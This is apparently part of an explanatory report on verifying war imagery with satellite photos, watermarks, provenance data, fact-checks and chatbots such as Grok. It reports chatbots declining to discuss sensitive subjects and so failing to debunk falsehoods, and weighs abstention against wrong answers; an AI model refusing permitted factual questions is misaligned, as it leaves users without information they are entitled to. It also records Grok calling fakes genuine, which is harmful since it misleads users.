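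Fresh satellite images were hard to get because Planet Labs, a large commercial satellite operator, imposed a two-week blackout on high-resolution pictures of the Middle East. An image from the previous year was still enough to expose the fake Bahrain picture, so Hvylya, a news site citing The Economist, overstates the problem in that case when it argues that the blackout left people with no ready baseline for checking fakes. The blackout mattered more for establishing the real damage, which requires pictures taken after the strike. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, said in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that such restrictions significantly delay verification.

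Satellite companies can sometimes use their own imagery to show whether a picture is real. After a militant attack on Niamey airport in Niger, Vantor's imagery helped confirm that pictures of the main civilian terminal on fire were fake, according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times (2026).

### What a watermark can and cannot show

The BBC's last piece of evidence about the Bahrain picture was SynthID, an invisible signal that several of Google's AI products embed in their output. Its detection showed that somebody had generated or edited the picture with a Google tool.

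The SynthID watermark that Google's AI tools left in the Bahrain image did not show how much of the picture had been changed. When Full Fact asked Google about a SynthID detection in another image, a spokesperson replied that the company could not tell how AI had been used or how much of the image it had changed. Someone who used a Google tool to brighten a genuine photograph could leave the same watermark as someone who invented the whole scene. Comparing the Bahrain image with the 2025 original showed what had changed, so the two pieces of evidence were much stronger together. Full Fact also used both kinds of evidence in April, when it found that an image of a destroyed American base in Kuwait contained SynthID and matched no genuine satellite imagery of US bases there (Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online*).

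A missing watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real. Google's detector checks only for Google's watermark, so it will miss a fake made with Sora or Seedance. Suppose that 50 out of 100 war pictures are fake, and that 15 of the fakes come from Google's tools and carry a readable watermark. The detector will find nothing in the other 85 pictures, of which 35 are fake. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is fake only from 50% to about 41%.

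Watermarks can't show that footage is genuine either, but provenance data might eventually do so. Under the technical standard C2PA, a camera or editing program can attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits. Such a record would have been useful for a video like the one from Minab. But Mahsa Alimardani, who also works for the human rights organisation WITNESS, told the Reuters Institute that most phones don't sign pictures, most AI models don't add provenance data and most platforms don't display it. She concluded that provenance "isn't yet a factor" in the conflict. Until these records are common, genuine videos will normally lack one, so a missing record is no reason for suspicion.

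### Asking an assistant narrower questions

Alex Mahadevan of MediaWise thinks Grok can help describe what is visible in a picture but should never be used on its own to verify one. He advised users to ask it narrow questions instead of "Is this real?" and warned against asking "Does this prove X attacked Y?" His suggested prompts in ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* include "Describe only what you can see" and "What details are unclear or uncertain?" Users can also ask it to list buildings, signs, number plates, uniforms and flags, or ask what they would need to confirm elsewhere.

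Grok gives users much more to check when it describes details in a video than when it only says the video shows Los Angeles. If it reads a shop sign, the user can look at the sign and search for the shop on a map. If it lists an Italian flag, the user can see whether the stripes are vertical.

Mahadevan based his advice on his expertise rather than a test comparing the prompts. Grok also made mistakes on narrow questions, such as when it misread the words on a missile as "Death to Israel." Its descriptions therefore provide leads that still need checking, and someone who can't read Persian or Arabic should get a second translation before relying on Grok's.

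Assistants can also run a technical check if they have the right tool. Tuquero suggests uploading a suspicious image to Gemini and asking whether it contains a SynthID watermark. This is an exception to the advice about narrow visual questions, because Gemini can use Google's detector to look for the watermark. General models do poorly when asked only whether a picture looks AI-generated.

### Passing on somebody else's check

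An assistant may be most useful when a person has already checked the footage. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations between the start of the war and the ceasefire on 8 April. ASL19 counted 560 mentions of Factnameh in Grok's replies up to the ceasefire, and 361 of them (64%) came on the first two days of the war.

Grok can evidently find good work by a small Persian-language service within hours and pass it on in other languages. But the number of mentions doesn't measure accuracy. The mentions were also heavily concentrated in two days when the Minab school was in the news everywhere, so the count is weak evidence about less famous footage.

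ASL19 cites earlier research finding that Grok improves when fact-checks are available, but does not name it. The source may be *Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, a conference paper presented in April 2026. It reports that Grok's accuracy is lowest when a false political story first appears and improves as experts comment on it. If the same holds in a war, Grok is least reliable when people most want an answer.

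*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* found a similar pattern in four other leading models. The researchers collected 2,268 answers about 63 fabricated stories from state influence operations. The models correctly rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the others. Part of the gap may be because fact-checkers choose better-known stories, which models might recognise anyway. The researchers also suspect that the fact-checks helped because they were in the models' training data. A fact-check published this morning would not be in that data, so an assistant has to find it by searching.

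Publishers can make that easier by adding labels in the ClaimReview format to their web pages, so that software such as a search engine can identify which claim an article checks and what the verdict is. They also have to let AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, reach the article. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organisations in 71 countries, surveyed just before the war, and 62.8% of those that answered did not block AI crawlers.

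ASL19 wants more organisations to check these settings, but some may have good reasons to block crawlers. In the same survey, 76% of organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, and only 2.9% had a formal agreement with an AI company. An organisation that opens its site may reach more people through Grok but lose visits from readers who might have donated. Asking fact-checkers for access would be easier if the companies that use their work paid for it.

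Access to evidence alone will not fix the errors. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that web search only moderately improved models' ratings of PolitiFact claims, even though the fact-checks were online. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a system for checking written claims made 62 errors on claims for which evidence was available. It already had the complete evidence in 56 of those cases, so better retrieval could not have prevented those errors.

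Full Fact found that Grok did not always use published fact-checks of fake pictures. Grok corrected its answer about a fake image of burning Jewish charity ambulances by referring to Full Fact's article. But it still described a fake picture of people forming a human chain at a power plant in Iran as genuine after Full Fact had debunked it. OpenAI objected that the trial used links to social media posts instead of the underlying files, so some errors may have come from failures to open the picture. Such failures would still matter on X, where people ask about posts.

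Published fact-checks are also much more useful for exposing fakes than for confirming genuine footage. Wack and Warren cite a collection of 118,112 claims, of which professional fact-checkers rated only 8.0% true. Fact-checkers have little reason to write about a real video unless somebody disputes it. An assistant that finds no fact-check should therefore treat the clip as unexamined, though a model that has learned from thousands of debunkings might treat it as suspicious.

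### A better answer under a strike video

Suppose someone posts a video of an explosion with the caption "Haifa port, ten minutes ago", and a user asks Grok whether it is real. Two news agencies have reported strikes on Haifa, but nobody has yet checked the video. A good reply could be short enough for X:

> "Two news agencies report strikes on Haifa tonight (links). I can't tell whether this video shows one of them. I found no fact-check and no confirmed location, but that doesn't mean the video is fake. I searched only by text, so I may have missed an older copy. A sign at 0:04 seems to read 'HaNamal', which you can compare with street photos."

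The reply reports the news about Haifa but doesn't treat it as evidence that the video is real. Grok often failed to make that distinction. Users learn whether Haifa is under attack and, before they share the clip, that nobody has confirmed it. They can also check the links and the sign themselves.

Grok should give a firmer reply once the evidence allows it. After BBC Verify published its findings about the Bahrain picture, "I can't tell" would have been needlessly vague. Grok could have linked to those findings, identified the picture as an altered image from February 2025, and added that Iran really had struck the base.

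In the Reuters Institute article, Alexios Mantzarlis similarly advises journalists who can't reach a place to share what they know and don't know before they have finished verifying.

### When people get no answer

A chatbot that declines to judge a video may still reduce people's trust in it. In two experiments with 705 Americans, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), people rated their trust in political headlines before and after questioning a chatbot. An "unverifiable" verdict generally lowered trust in both true and false headlines, although the drop was not always statistically significant. If the same happens with footage, replying "I can't tell" under a genuine video of a bombed school would make some people doubt it. The last sentence of the model reply is meant to limit that effect, but nobody has tested whether it would.

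People who get no answer from a chatbot may turn to a less reliable source, such as the most confident stranger in a thread on X. In NPR's test of written propaganda, chatbots failed less often than traditional search engines, and NPR found that some of the AI summaries above search results deserved more caution.

Refusing to answer is a mistake when good evidence exists. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report for NewsGuard that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive.

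Whether abstaining does more good than harm depends on how often the assistant would be wrong. Let *e* be the share of its answers that are wrong, *s* the share of users who look elsewhere when they get no verdict, and *w* the share of those users who find a wrong answer. If users believe the answers they get, answering misleads a share *e* of them and abstaining misleads *s* × *w*.

Suppose that when Grok abstains, 60% of users look elsewhere and half of those find a wrong answer. Abstaining then misleads 30% of users. In the Spanish study of Grok during the World Cup, about half of its verdicts on images and videos were not correct, compared with about 4% of its verdicts on written claims. At those rates, Grok should abstain on unchecked footage and answer questions about written claims. Abstaining on footage would mislead more users than answering only if more than half of all users found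 a wrong answer elsewhere. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, although wrongly dismissing evidence of a real attack may be worse than most.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in 2024 most chatbots were trained to avoid most questions about news and politics. By 2025, the chatbots NewsGuard tested answered every prompt, and the share of answers containing false information had risen from 18% to 35%. The chatbots had also gained web search, so answering more questions may explain only part of the rise.

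Restoring that caution only where it is needed may be difficult. Research reviewed in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) suggests that large models tend to give wrong answers when the evidence is insufficient, while small ones sometimes decline to answer even when they have enough. A model's stated confidence is not a reliable guide either. xAI could instead allow Grok to give a verdict on war footage only when it can link to a page about that particular clip. This rule would have blocked the answer about the Skirball Fire unless Grok had found such a page, but Grok could still have told users that strikes had set Tehran's oil depots on fire.
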